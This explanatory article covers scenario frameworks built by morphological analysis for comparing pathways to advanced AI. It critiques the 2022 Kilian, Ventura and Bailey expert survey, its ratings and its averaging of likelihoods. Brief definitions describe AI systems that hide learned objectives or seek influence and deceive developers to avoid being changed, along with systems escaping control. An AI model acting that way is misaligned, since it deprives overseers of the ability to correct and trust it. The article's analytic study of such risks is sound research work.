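# Scenario frameworks with many dimensions for comparing the risk and controllability of paths to advanced AI

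## What these frameworks are and how they are built

Scenario frameworks with many dimensions are tools for thinking about how advanced AI might arrive, where "advanced AI" usually means systems that match or outperform people across a wide range of mental work. Their builders divide the topic into questions, called dimensions, such as how fast the systems improve and who has access to them. They then list a few possible answers, called conditions, for each dimension. A configuration combines one condition from every dimension to outline a possible future. A scenario is a configuration, or a group of similar ones, written out as a story, and a pathway is the course of development that leads to it. Researchers and governments then compare how dangerous each pathway is and how much people could still steer it.

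Several of these frameworks use general morphological analysis, a method from the 1940s for problems with many parts and few useful numbers. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied it to fourteen dimensions of AI development. The British government used it for its AI scenarios for 2030, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used it for scenarios it published in 2025.

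### Why one forecast, or four quadrants, is too few

A single forecast usually extends one trend without specifying what has to stay the same for the trend to last. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) gives an example from astronomy. In 1964 Nikolai Kardashev assumed that humanity's energy use would grow by 1% a year and calculated that it would equal the sun's whole output in 3,200 years. He used this projection to build a scale of civilisations that people who search for extraterrestrial technology still use. The 2024 paper instead combines different kinds of economy, government, society and technology into ten consistent scenarios for the next thousand years, without assigning them probabilities. Kardashev's future is the only one of the ten with growth rapid enough to lead to expansion between the stars. A forecast that human-level AI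 will arrive in the 2030s similarly leaves out who will hold the systems and whether anyone could stop them.

Scenario planners usually pick two uncertainties, make them the axes of a two-by-two grid, and write one scenario for each quadrant. Suppose the axes are the speed of takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it) and whether states have signed a binding agreement. The quadrant "fast takeoff, no agreement" then includes both a world in which one company alone has the systems and a world in which anybody can download them. These call for different preparations, because people have to worry about what the company does with its power in the first world and what any terrorist group might do in the second. CFG chose morphological analysis because it could handle more than two axes.

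An advantage of the grid is that people can remember its four stories. Users of the longer method also end up with a small set, often around ten or fewer, but they look at the rest before discarding them and can show why they did.

### Zwicky's box

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed a method for laying out all the solutions to a problem before judging any of them. According to Tom Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2002), he used it to classify astronomical objects, study jet and rocket engines and think about the law of space travel, and he promoted it until his death in 1974. The method uses a table, sometimes called a Zwicky box. Ritchey's example has five colours, five textures and three sizes, which gives 75 cells, each for one possible kind of object. A box with more than three dimensions can't be drawn, so analysts list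 the dimensions as columns and pick one entry from each.

Zwicky worked by hand, which kept his tables small. In the early 1990s, Ritchey and his colleagues at the Swedish defence research agency began extending an older technique for building typologies, and thought they were doing something new until they came across Zwicky's work (Ritchey 2009, *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*). By 1995 they had software for it. One of their projects concerned Sweden's bomb shelters, an expense that needed a new justification after the Cold War. Their table had ten dimensions, covering technical, financial, political and ethical questions, and more than 500,000 configurations. The version Ritchey uses for teaching has six dimensions and 2,304 configurations.

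### A worked example

The steps are easiest to follow on a small AI case. First the analyst chooses the dimensions, here three, and then defines the conditions of each:

- Takeoff: fast or slow.
- Access to the most capable systems: one developer, a few developers, or everyone. The last would follow if the best systems were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
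- Binding agreement among states on who may build or hold such systems: yes or no.

The third step is to combine the conditions. Multiplying the number of conditions in each dimension gives the number of configurations, which here is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

Next comes the consistency assessment, in which the analyst takes conditions two at a time, always from different dimensions, and asks whether both could hold in the same world. Takeoff against access gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, takeoff against agreement 2 × 2 = 4, and access against agreement 3 × 2 = 6. That makes 16 pairs to check. In general, for dimensions with n₁, n₂, … n_k conditions:

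configurations = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k

pairs to check = the sum of n_i × n_j over all pairs of dimensions

Fifteen of the sixteen pairs pass. "Everyone has access" and "binding agreement" fail as a pair because an agreement that limits who may hold the systems is not in force if everyone holds them. Striking out that pair removes the two configurations that contain it, one for each speed of takeoff, and leaves ten.

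| Access | Binding agreement | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| One developer | No | Kept | Kept |
| A few developers | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| A few developers | No | Kept | Kept |
| Everyone | Yes | Struck out | Struck out |
| Everyone | No | Kept | Kept |

At this size the check is a waste of effort, because it takes sixteen judgements to sort twelve configurations. It saves effort in larger tables, because a new dimension multiplies the configurations but only adds to the pairs. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) uses a table whose five dimensions have 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 conditions, which gives 768 configurations and 144 pairs. Nine dimensions of four conditions each give 262,144 configurations, far too many for a committee to read, but only 576 pairs, which a patient committee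 can work through.

The same arithmetic means that one mistaken exclusion can remove many configurations. In the table with 768 configurations, ruling out one pair of conditions between two four-condition dimensions removes 48 configurations, a sixteenth of the total, without anyone looking at them individually.

### What counts as a contradiction

Ritchey gives three grounds for ruling out a pair. Some pairs are logically impossible. In the shelter study, for example, giving shelters to "only largest cities" could not be combined with "all get same shelter quality". Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as earthquakes and a strategy of preventing the hazard. Others are possible, but the group rejects them on normative grounds because it thinks they are bad practice or wrong. Fire chiefs in one Swedish project ruled out giving a rescue service specialised equipment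 without the training to use it, although a government could do so.

In AI scenarios, the normative ground for excluding a combination is the dangerous one, because a group that rejects a future as unacceptable removes the kind of future it was supposed to prepare for. Ritchey's 2002 paper therefore allows only logical and empirical judgements in the first round. CFG used a looser filter and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. That is a reasonable way to get a readable set, but a combination left out of it may still be possible.

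Whether two conditions are compatible depends on their wording. The strike in the small example holds only because the agreement restricts who may build or hold the systems. If it just required developers to report accidents, it could coexist with access for everyone, and all twelve configurations would survive. Ritchey regards this sensitivity as a benefit, because a group notices vague definitions as soon as it has to decide whether two of them are compatible. He calls this step a "garbage detector". He also wants the group to write down its reason for every strike immediately, since people forget the reasons quickly and will later be asked for them.

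Beginners tend to rule out too many combinations. Ritchey advises checking whether each pair of dimensions is directly connected. For example, the argument that a fast takeoff would leave one developer far ahead, with no reason to accept limits, depends on a third dimension, access. If sound, it counts against combining "one developer" with "binding agreement", rather than "fast takeoff" with "binding agreement". Ruling out the takeoff pair would also exclude futures in which a few developers advance quickly under an agreement that their governments signed years earlier.

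Checking pairs can also remove too little. For example, a slow takeoff with one developer and no agreement passes every pairwise check. A slow takeoff with one developer is possible if an agreement keeps rivals out, a slow takeoff without an agreement is easy to imagine, and one developer without an agreement could result from a takeoff too fast for anyone else to catch up. All three together are much harder to believe, since rivals would have years to catch up and nothing to stop them, so the combination should probably be removed. CFG examined triplets as well as pairs, which deals with cases like this but requires many more judgements.

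In most of the tables Ritchey has seen, between 1% and 10% of the configurations survive the consistency check. He says a much larger share tends to survive in scenarios of the distant future, because so little can be ruled out with confidence. AI looks like such a case. If a check meant to test only consistency reduces a table about AI to a handful of futures, the people applying it probably also excluded some configurations because they thought them unlikely.

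### From survivors to scenarios

The method has no rule for choosing which surviving configurations to write up. CFG grouped similar configurations by their main features and wrote a scenario for each group. Ritchey prefers to explore the finished table by fixing one condition and seeing which configurations remain. In the small example, fixing "binding agreement" leaves four configurations, all with one developer or a few.

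The assessment separates possible combinations of conditions from impossible ones, so finding an agreement in four of the ten that remain does not make an agreement 40% likely. The number of remaining combinations with or without an agreement depends on how finely the analyst divided the conditions. Splitting "a few developers" into "two" and "three to five" would change the count even though nothing in the world had changed.

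Practitioners disagree about whether the dimensions should be independent. Haqq-Misra and colleagues list independence as one mark of a good dimension, and CFG selected for it. Ritchey thinks that insisting on it defeats the purpose in policy work, where overlapping dimensions often come from different parties to a dispute and the overlap shows where their positions conflict. He seems right when the question is which conditions can coexist, because overlap then only adds a few combinations to rule out. Overlap becomes a serious problem when someone multiplies probabilities, because the probability that two conditions both hold equals the product of their separate probabilities only when neither makes the other more or less likely.

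### Kinds of risk, and differential risk

Comparing pathways by risk requires knowing what kind of harm is at stake. The common classes come from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) restates them for catastrophic harm. Misuse risk covers harm that people cause on purpose, for example by using an AI system to design a pathogen. Accident risk covers harm that nobody intended. Structural risk arises from how AI changes the situation in which companies and states act, even if every system works as designed and nobody abuses it. Kilian and colleagues give the example of automation in and around nuclear command, which could weaken the trust that deterrence depends on.

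Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Koessler and Schuett count misalignment among the accidents, whereas Kilian and colleagues have a separate class, agential risk, for systems that pursue goals on their own. The classes also overlap. If competition leads a company to skimp on testing and release a misaligned system, the result is an accident with a structural cause, and anyone adding up risks by class could count it twice.

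Differential risk is the difference in risk between pathways. The comparison is clearest when two pathways differ in only one dimension, because that dimension then accounts for the whole difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fast takeoff with a few developers has a 10% chance of catastrophe without an agreement and a 4% chance with one. The differential risk is six percentage points, however unlikely the agreement is, because each figure assumes that its pathway occurs.

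The ten surviving configurations allow seventeen clean comparisons of this kind. None shows what an agreement would do in a world where everyone has access, because the assessment removed one of the two configurations needed for that comparison. The analyst also can't assume that the six points apply to a slow takeoff or a lone developer. A single total would hide the fact that different kinds of risk can move in opposite directions. For example, opening access to everyone probably raises the risk of misuse while lowering the risk that one company dominates the rest.

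Differential technological development is a related idea with a similar name. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022), emphasizing relative timing. They recommend advancing technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it, and delaying the risky one where useful. They call this "one lens" for finding options, not a substitute for wider governance. The proposal amounts to adding a dimension to a scenario framework, the order in which technologies arrive, and claiming that the differential risk along it is large.

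The two sorts of technology are hard to tell apart. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of missile shields, which sound defensive but might tempt their owner to strike first. He also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting, because it could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology. Few people who worry about AI would put it on that list now. How a technology is classified depends on an estimate of differential risk, which can change.

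### Two meanings of controllability

People who call a pathway "controllable" may mean that it allows control of AI systems, which is the ability to direct, correct and stop them. They may also mean that people have influence over the pathway, which is the ability to use policy, agreements or research to change which future comes about.

Control of AI systems can be high while influence over the pathway is low. This could happen in a race between two states whose systems follow their operators' orders exactly and shut down when told to, if neither government dares to slow down first and the rest of the world has no say. The reverse could happen in a slow takeoff with three developers, a binding agreement and inspectors on site, if nobody has found a reliable way to correct the systems' behaviour. Control would be low, but influence would be high because governments could halt training or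 hold back a release while researchers worked on the problem. Influence would not stay high if a system that nobody could stop got out.

Kilian and colleagues put both meanings into one class called control, which covers technical safety as well as corporate and international governance. This is not a problem if readers look at the dimensions one by one, but the two imagined worlds would get about the same overall score for the class. CFG separates the two meanings, with one dimension for whether a method exists to make very capable systems share their developers' goals and another for whether states have a binding agreement.

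How much influence people have depends heavily on the other dimensions. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviewed attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to blinding laser weapons. He found that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap to develop in secret, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviewed worked completely. By these tests, AI that only a few developers can afford to build is a fair candidate for restriction because it needs large, visible facilities, but a poor one because the incentives to build it are strong. AI that everyone can download is a poor candidate by nearly every test.

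A rating of influence over an AI pathway also needs a date, because influence changes over time. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that the people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most. For example, one company's decision or one government's order can stop the release of an open-weight model, but a week after release there may be copies in a hundred countries.

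## Fourteen dimensions of AI development and how experts rated them

Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey worked at the National Intelligence University, where the United States government trains intelligence staff. They put the first version of their study online in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023. Most morphological studies rely on one small group of experts meeting in person. Kilian and his colleagues thought that opinion on advanced AI was too divided for that, so they sent a questionnaire to a much wider group. It asked respondents to score how likely each condition was and how much it would affect security if it came about.

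### The dimensions and their conditions

The framework groups its dimensions into three classes. Technological transition covers the technology itself, including how capable it becomes, how fast, and who gets it. Socio-technical ecology covers competition between developers and which dangers dominate. The control class includes safety, governance, and who builds the first advanced systems and where.

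| Class | Dimension | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transition | Capability and generality | Low; moderate; AI ecology; AGI |
| | Takeoff | Slow; moderate uncontrolled; moderate competitive; fast |
| | Diffusion | Decentralised; multipolar; centralised |
| | Timeline | Under 20 years; 20 to 40 years; over 40 years |
| | Accelerant | Compute overhang; innovation; embodiment or new data |
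| | Paradigm | Current; new; hybrid |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | Cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race |
| | Dominant risk class | Misuse; failures; structural |
| | Technical safety risk | Goal alignment; influence-seeking; inner alignment |
| Control | AI safety technique | Current techniques scale up; new techniques; custom techniques |
| | Actor | Coalition of states; country; institution; individual |
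| | Region | US and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa or Latin America and the Caribbean |
| | International governance | Weak; moderate; strong |
| | Corporate safety governance | Decreased; moderate; strengthened |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a single system that is as capable as people in every domain and could then improve itself. In an AI ecology, many interacting systems adapt and evolve until they match or exceed people across many fields. Kilian and colleagues took this idea from Eric Drexler, who had argued that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services instead of one agent.

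Both moderate takeoffs last between months and just under a decade. In the uncontrolled one, AI improves faster than people expected and institutions can't keep up. In the competitive one, governments and companies see the change coming and pursue it to get ahead of each other. In a fast takeoff, a system at about human level improves itself into superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

Diffusion describes who has the systems. It is decentralised if anyone can get them and run them cheaply, multipolar if leading companies in several countries have roughly equal systems, and centralised if one laboratory or government programme has the only system. A compute overhang is existing computing power that developers have not yet learned to use well. Someone who finds a much more efficient method could make rapid gains without buying more chips. Embodiment means that a system learns through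 a real or simulated body.

The three technical safety risks are different ways misalignment could persist. Goal alignment fails when developers can't get a system to pursue the right objective. Inner alignment fails when training seems to have worked but the system has learned a different objective, which stays hidden until circumstances change. Influence-seeking, also called power-seeking, means systems acquire resources and deceive people to avoid being changed. "Custom techniques" is the most pessimistic condition for safety research, because every new system would need its own method of control.

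Some definitions cover more than their labels suggest. Weak international governance includes a world where governments prepare no better than they did in 2022, so respondents could choose it without expecting anything to get worse. Monopolisation extends to companies that no government or international institution can control.

Kilian and colleagues give the number of conditions as 47, but their own definitions for the 14 dimensions add up to 46. Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three, which makes 16 + 30 = 46. Their multiplication also uses 46:

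4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544 configurations

The total of about 15 million is correct for the framework as defined. A 47th condition, added to one of the three-condition dimensions, would raise it to 20,155,392, about five million more. When Kilian published an earlier appeal for respondents, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, he had 13 dimensions and 43 conditions. Adding a dimension with three conditions gives 46, and adding one with four gives 47, so he may have miscounted the last addition.

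### Who answered, and what they were asked

The authors listed universities and research groups that worked on AI risk, companies with AI safety teams, and organisations concerned with existential risk. They also approached published machine-learning researchers and risk analysts, and recruited through AI alignment forums and conferences. Kilian, then a graduate student, also posted open invitations online. In one, *AI Alternative Futures*, he told readers they could skip any question.

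The authors acknowledge a strong Western bias in the survey's sample, which matters most for the question of which region will develop advanced AI first. To tell experts from enthusiasts, they used two closing questions about how familiar respondents were with AI safety and AI governance. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check the answers. "Expert" here therefore means someone who works on AI or its risks, or who says they know the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later study of 272 experts, had a stricter requirement of at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications.

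Kilian and colleagues received 79 completed surveys for likelihood but only 42 for impact. They think many scientists found the impact questions less intuitive because they require speculation and value judgements. Unlike most machine-learning researchers, analysts in government and policy institutes do this kind of "what if" reasoning professionally. Kilian had warned in his online appeal that the impact section was vague and hard to judge. He asked people to pick the best or worst option available and assured them that the output would make sense.

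That instruction affects what the impact scores mean. Respondents used a five-step scale from a great increase in security to a great decrease, with "no effect" in the middle. In another version of the questionnaire, *Scenario Mapping*, Kilian told respondents to choose the most and least harmful conditions if every condition in a group looked harmful. A middling score for one technical safety risk could then mean only that a respondent thought the other two were worse. Comparisons within a dimension are therefore fairly safe, but comparisons across dimensions are much less so.

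The likelihood scale had a more basic problem, because the form, *Instructions*, gave two conflicting sets of percentages for its five steps from very unlikely to very likely. "Very likely" meant 80–95% in the introduction but 91–100% just above the questions, where "likely" covered 61–90%. Someone who thought a condition 85% likely could therefore have ticked either box.

Definitions also varied between versions. The published study defines a fast takeoff as taking minutes, hours or days. The form had "hours/days" in the description and "hours/weeks" beside the answer. A spreadsheet version, also called *AI Alternative Futures*, extended the range to months. An expert could reasonably believe in a takeoff lasting several months but find one lasting a few hours absurd.

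The change in "AI ecology" is worse because it affects one of the study's main findings. Respondents gave the condition a likelihood of 0.66, the highest in its dimension, and the authors report confidence in environments with many interacting agents. But the corresponding answer on the form was "high narrow", meaning systems at or above human level that each work only in their own domain. It did not mention interaction or evolution. Some respondents may have had these in mind, because Kilian had linked a document of definitions, but he also told them they could probably skip it if they knew the concepts. The 0.66 is therefore decent evidence that people expected powerful specialised systems, but weak evidence that they expected an ecosystem of agents.

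Kilian asked respondents to assume that AI could reach radically transformative abilities this century, including the ability to improve itself, and that no other catastrophe would interrupt development. The ratings therefore leave out most of the doubt about whether advanced AI will arrive. These assumptions probably lowered the scores for conditions such as slow takeoff.

Replying to a comment on his appeal, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said he was learning a lot about how not to design one. He had also told respondents repeatedly that he wanted to build scenarios, not make a forecast. The problem is that the published study converts the answers into numbers with two decimal places and describes some of them as probabilities.

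### The ratings

The table gives the ratings for takeoff, diffusion and timeline, which the authors consider central to the course of development, and for six conditions from other dimensions. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and a higher impact rating means more damage to security. The last column shows the product of the two ratings.

| Condition | Dimension | Impact | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
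| Fast takeoff | Takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Arms race | Race dynamics | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Influence-seeking | Technical safety risk | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Under 20 years | Timeline | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Centralised | Diffusion | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| AGI | Capability and generality | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Goal alignment | Technical safety risk | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Failures | Dominant risk class | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
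| Moderate uncontrolled | Takeoff | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 20 to 40 years | Timeline | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Multipolar | Diffusion | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Moderate competitive | Takeoff | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Decentralised | Diffusion | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Over 40 years | Timeline | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Slow takeoff | Takeoff | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Cooperation | Race dynamics | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

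Respondents rated faster takeoffs and shorter timelines as more dangerous. They also rated a single owner as more dangerous than a few, and a few as more dangerous than everyone. The ownership ranking is surprising, since wider ownership could increase the risk of misuse. Respondents may have worried more about concentrated power, or pictured the single owner as the winner of a fast takeoff.

Respondents also expected companies to dominate. They put the likelihood of monopolisation and of a Western origin above 0.60, and the likelihood of a hybrid paradigm, meaning current machine learning plus something more, above 0.70.

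Kilian and colleagues think the modest likelihoods for fast takeoff and centralised diffusion reflect researchers finding flaws in the classic argument about AI risk, in which one system rapidly improves itself beyond anyone's control. They associate this argument with Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some researchers were certainly finding flaws in it, but 0.45 falls in the "even chance" band under both sets of percentages, which is far from dismissal. The average could also hide a split. If half the respondents had chosen "very likely" and half "very unlikely", the result would be about the same as if everyone had chosen "even chance".

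Influence-seeking, by contrast, scored much higher for likelihood than the authors had expected. Their evidence for it includes a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Over many rounds, the agents learned to build shelters, use ramps and keep objects away from the other team, without being told how to use the objects. This shows that agents can learn that holding resources helps them win. The definition that respondents rated also includes deceiving developers, and the experiment does not show that a more capable system would do that.

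### What multiplying the ratings can mean

Risk analysts often multiply impact by likelihood to prioritize risks. Doing so here changes the ranking considerably. Fast takeoff has the highest impact in the table but drops to fifth, behind an arms race, influence-seeking, goal alignment, and failures. The 20-to-40-year timeline rises from tenth for impact to sixth, with a score just below that of fast takeoff.

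The product of likelihood and impact is not an expected harm, because the survey's likelihood ratings are not probabilities, its impact ratings do not measure amounts of harm, and an impact of zero does not mean no harm.

The likelihoods in the timeline dimension add up to 1.51 (0.42 + 0.66 + 0.43), even though its conditions are mutually exclusive. Respondents rated each condition separately, so their answers did not have to add up to one. On the impact scale, "no effect" was the middle answer rather than zero, so it would score 0.5 if the steps are evenly spaced. A condition that was certain to happen but had no effect would then get a product of 0.5, higher than the product for fast takeoff.

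One crude repair is to subtract 0.5 from every impact rating before multiplying, so that "no effect" counts as zero:

- Arms race: 0.36 × 0.67 = 0.24
- Influence-seeking: 0.34 × 0.65 = 0.22
- Fast takeoff: 0.38 × 0.45 = 0.17
- Goal alignment, and also failures: 0.20 × 0.74 = 0.15
- Under 20 years: 0.28 × 0.42 = 0.12
- 20 to 40 years: 0.09 × 0.66 = 0.06

Fast takeoff returns to third. The two timelines swap places, and the earlier one now scores about twice as high as the later one. Only the zero point has changed, not the survey answers. Any ranking that depends on where the zero point is set deserves little trust. The new ranking isn't correct either, because it still treats the likelihoods as probabilities and the steps as evenly spaced.

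An arms race and influence-seeking rank first and second among these conditions by both calculations. Ranking conditions by the product is reasonable because it identifies those that respondents considered both harmful and likely, and it suggests where an analyst with limited time might begin. But the product does not measure how much more dangerous one condition is than another, and the products can't be added to give the risk of a whole pathway. An arms race might make influence-seeking more likely, for example by cutting the time for testing, and a sum would miss that connection.

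The two averages in each product also come from different numbers of people, with up to 79 rating likelihood and up to 42 rating impact. If the people comfortable with speculative questions were also more worried about AI, the average impact scores would be higher than if the whole group had answered.

A planner may have good reasons to ignore the product, because it can give a terrible event with an even chance of happening a similar score to a nuisance that is nearly certain. Someone responsible for preventing catastrophes would keep fast takeoff near the top of the list because of its impact rating of 0.88, wherever it ranks in the last column.

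### Which dimensions policy can change

Kilian and colleagues describe the control class as the main area in which people can influence the outcome. The class includes governance. Governments can agree on inspections, perhaps modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and companies can accept common safety standards and let outsiders check their compliance. The class also includes technical safety, because Kilian and colleagues doubt that regulation could solve problems such as hidden objectives without better techniques.

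Their AI safety dimension doesn't fit this description very well. Its possible conditions are that current techniques will work on much more capable systems, that researchers will need new techniques, or that each system will need its own. Which of these is true is mostly a matter of fact that researchers have yet to discover. A government can fund research to improve the chance that someone finds a method in time, but it can't decide that the current methods will scale up.

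Region and actor fit even less well, and their classification seems unsettled. The paper counts both among the five dimensions of control, and the worksheet lists both under governance and control, but a caption describes them as components of socio-technical ecology, shown with control "for simplicity".

The caption's classification is better. A country's policy can affect where advanced AI first appears, for instance through subsidies or restrictions on chip exports, and a government could change the actor by nationalising a company, a case the study includes. But the two dimensions describe who would be in a position to exercise control, not the means of doing so. A government that can license a company at home may have no authority over the same kind of company abroad. The region dimension counts Japan and Australia as Western and puts Russia and the Middle East in Asia-Pacific, so it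 follows political alliances more than geography and is closely related to race dynamics.

Some of the best opportunities for policy are in the other two classes. Governments can choose cooperation over an arms race if enough of them do so together, and diffusion depends partly on decisions about releasing open-weight models. An official who looked only at the control class would miss both opportunities and spend time on which continent develops advanced AI first.

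### How the ratings look after 2022

All these scores are judgements from 2022, and the timeline ratings are the most visibly outdated. The authors' examples of surprising progress at the time were PaLM, a Google language model that could explain its reasoning, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks.

Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years at 0.66, compared with 0.43 for over 40 years and 0.42 for under 20 years. Rescaled to add up to one, these would be about 44%, 28% and 28%, though this is only a rough aid to comparison. The date ranges overlap because the study defines "under 20 years" as before 2040 and "20 to 40 years" as between 2035 and 2070, so someone who expected advanced AI in 2037 could have chosen either. The form also mistakenly described the over-40-year condition as arrival before 2040.

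Even so, the answers were close to mainstream opinion at the time. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put similar questions to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task was about 2060, inside Kilian's middle band. A repeat of the survey a year later gave 2047, thirteen years earlier. AI Impacts required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while Kilian and colleagues asked only about most cognitive tasks. The easier target should arrive sooner, so Kilian's respondents, if anything, expected slightly slower progress.

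More recent forecasters expect it much sooner. In a survey of predictions about AI progress during 2025, half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also gives a median of 2030 for these forecasters, using a definition limited to cognitive tasks. Nine in ten of them would therefore consider "under 20 years" more likely than not, whereas Kilian's respondents rated it lowest of the three.

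These forecasters are not a cross-section of AI experts. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the technology would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI considers such views fairly common in the AI safety community, where Kilian also found some of his respondents. The two groups were made up of different people, but their answers differ enough that opinion in that community has probably changed a lot. The forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks and too low on revenue growth. That is some reason to take the forecasters seriously, but it lends little support to a date of 2030, because predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting when machines will do everything.

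Of the other conditions, events since 2022 have refuted outright only low capability, under which AI would stay roughly as capable as it was in 2022 for the rest of the century. Slow takeoff, with only incremental progress over decades, now looks less plausible. The current paradigm looks more plausible, since developers have got this far mainly by scaling up and further training the same broad family of neural networks. A supporter of the hybrid paradigm could reply that some of the new training methods are the missing ingredient, and the definitions are too loose to settle the argument.

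The evidence on diffusion favours the multipolar condition, since both the United States and China have leading companies, but open-weight models have also spread widely, which partly fits the "decentralised" condition. American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which began a month before the study appeared, are evidence for an arms race. The international summits on AI safety that began in 2023 are evidence for cooperation and stronger governance, though much weaker evidence than a treaty with inspections would be. The respondents rated influence-seeking before companies sold AI agents that carry out long tasks on real computer systems, so anyone repeating the survey could now ask about the recorded behaviour of such agents instead of a game of hide-and-seek.

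## How the ratings became four futures, and where the calculation fails

To build scenarios, Kilian and colleagues had to combine the ratings of separate conditions. They paired the conditions and gave each pair its own impact and likelihood. They then removed pairs that made no sense, looked for patterns in how the ratings rose and fell together, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups, which they wrote up as four futures. The calculation first goes wrong in the scoring of pairs, which breaks a basic rule of probability.

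### Averaging two ratings

The likelihood of a pair is the average of the likelihoods of its two conditions, and its impact is the average of their impacts. The authors' own example combines AGI (impact 0.74, likelihood 0.51) with a moderate competitive takeoff (0.50 and 0.55):

impact = (0.74 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.62, which they print as 0.6

likelihood = (0.51 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.53

If the likelihoods are probabilities, AGI has a 51% chance of arriving. Every future with both AGI and a competitive takeoff is also a future with AGI, so the chance of getting both can't be higher than 51%, but averaging gives 53%.

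How far the joint probability (the probability that both conditions hold) falls below 51% depends on how the two are related. For two conditions with probabilities p and q, the limits are:

highest possible value = the smaller of p and q = 0.51

lowest possible value = p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative = 0.51 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.06

The joint probability is highest if AGI always comes with a competitive takeoff. It is lowest if the two coincide as rarely as possible, but that minimum is above zero because their probabilities add up to more than one. If the two were independent, the joint probability would be 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28, and the study's figure is almost twice that.

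The method breaks the upper limit for every pair whose likelihoods differ, because the average of two unequal numbers is larger than the smaller one.

The error gets worse as a scenario gains conditions. Emergence, the most dangerous of the four futures, includes a fast takeoff (0.45), centralised diffusion (0.38) and a timeline under 20 years (0.42), which average 0.42. It also includes AGI (0.51), an arms race (0.67) and influence-seeking (0.65), which raise the average to 0.51, even though adding conditions can't make a scenario more likely. The joint probability of all six can't exceed 0.38, the lowest rating, and would be about 0.016 if they were independent. They probably aren't, since an arms race could bring AGI sooner, and the ratings don't determine where the joint probability lies between zero and 0.38.

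The ratings weren't really probabilities. They add up to 1.51 for the timeline, 1.53 for diffusion and 1.88 for takeoff. One possible explanation is that *Instructions*, the survey form, told respondents that many of the conditions overlapped. But the published date ranges for the timeline overlap only between 2035 and 2040 and between about 2062 and 2070, so at least 51% of the probability would have to fall in those 13 years to produce the total. And if conditions in the same dimension can hold together, choosing one from each dimension no longer defines a distinct future.

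The ratings may instead be only ranks, which is closer to what Kilian told respondents. In that case, the average for two conditions shows either that both scored fairly high or that a high score made up for a low one, but not whether the two would occur together. For example, fast and slow takeoff average 0.39, although they can't both happen.

Averaging the impacts has a similar fault. A fast takeoff (0.88) with cooperation (0.13) gets an impact of about 0.5, roughly where "no effect" would fall. Cooperation might well make a fast takeoff safer, but it might also be nearly useless, because a system that becomes superintelligent within hours would leave governments no time to consult each other. Averaging treats the benefit and the danger as if they cancel out, but no respondent gave an opinion on whether they do.

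In *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, Kilian noted that conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one condition given that another holds, could replace the averages. That would have required asking about pairs of conditions, which would have made the survey much longer. Some other modellers explicitly choose how events depend on each other. For instance, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) requires the analyst to choose a dependency relation before running any simulations, so critics at least have a stated assumption to dispute.

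### Removing pairs

In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian planned to give each pair of conditions, such as a fast takeoff with moderate distribution, a consistency ranking. The respondents couldn't provide these rankings because they rated every condition separately.

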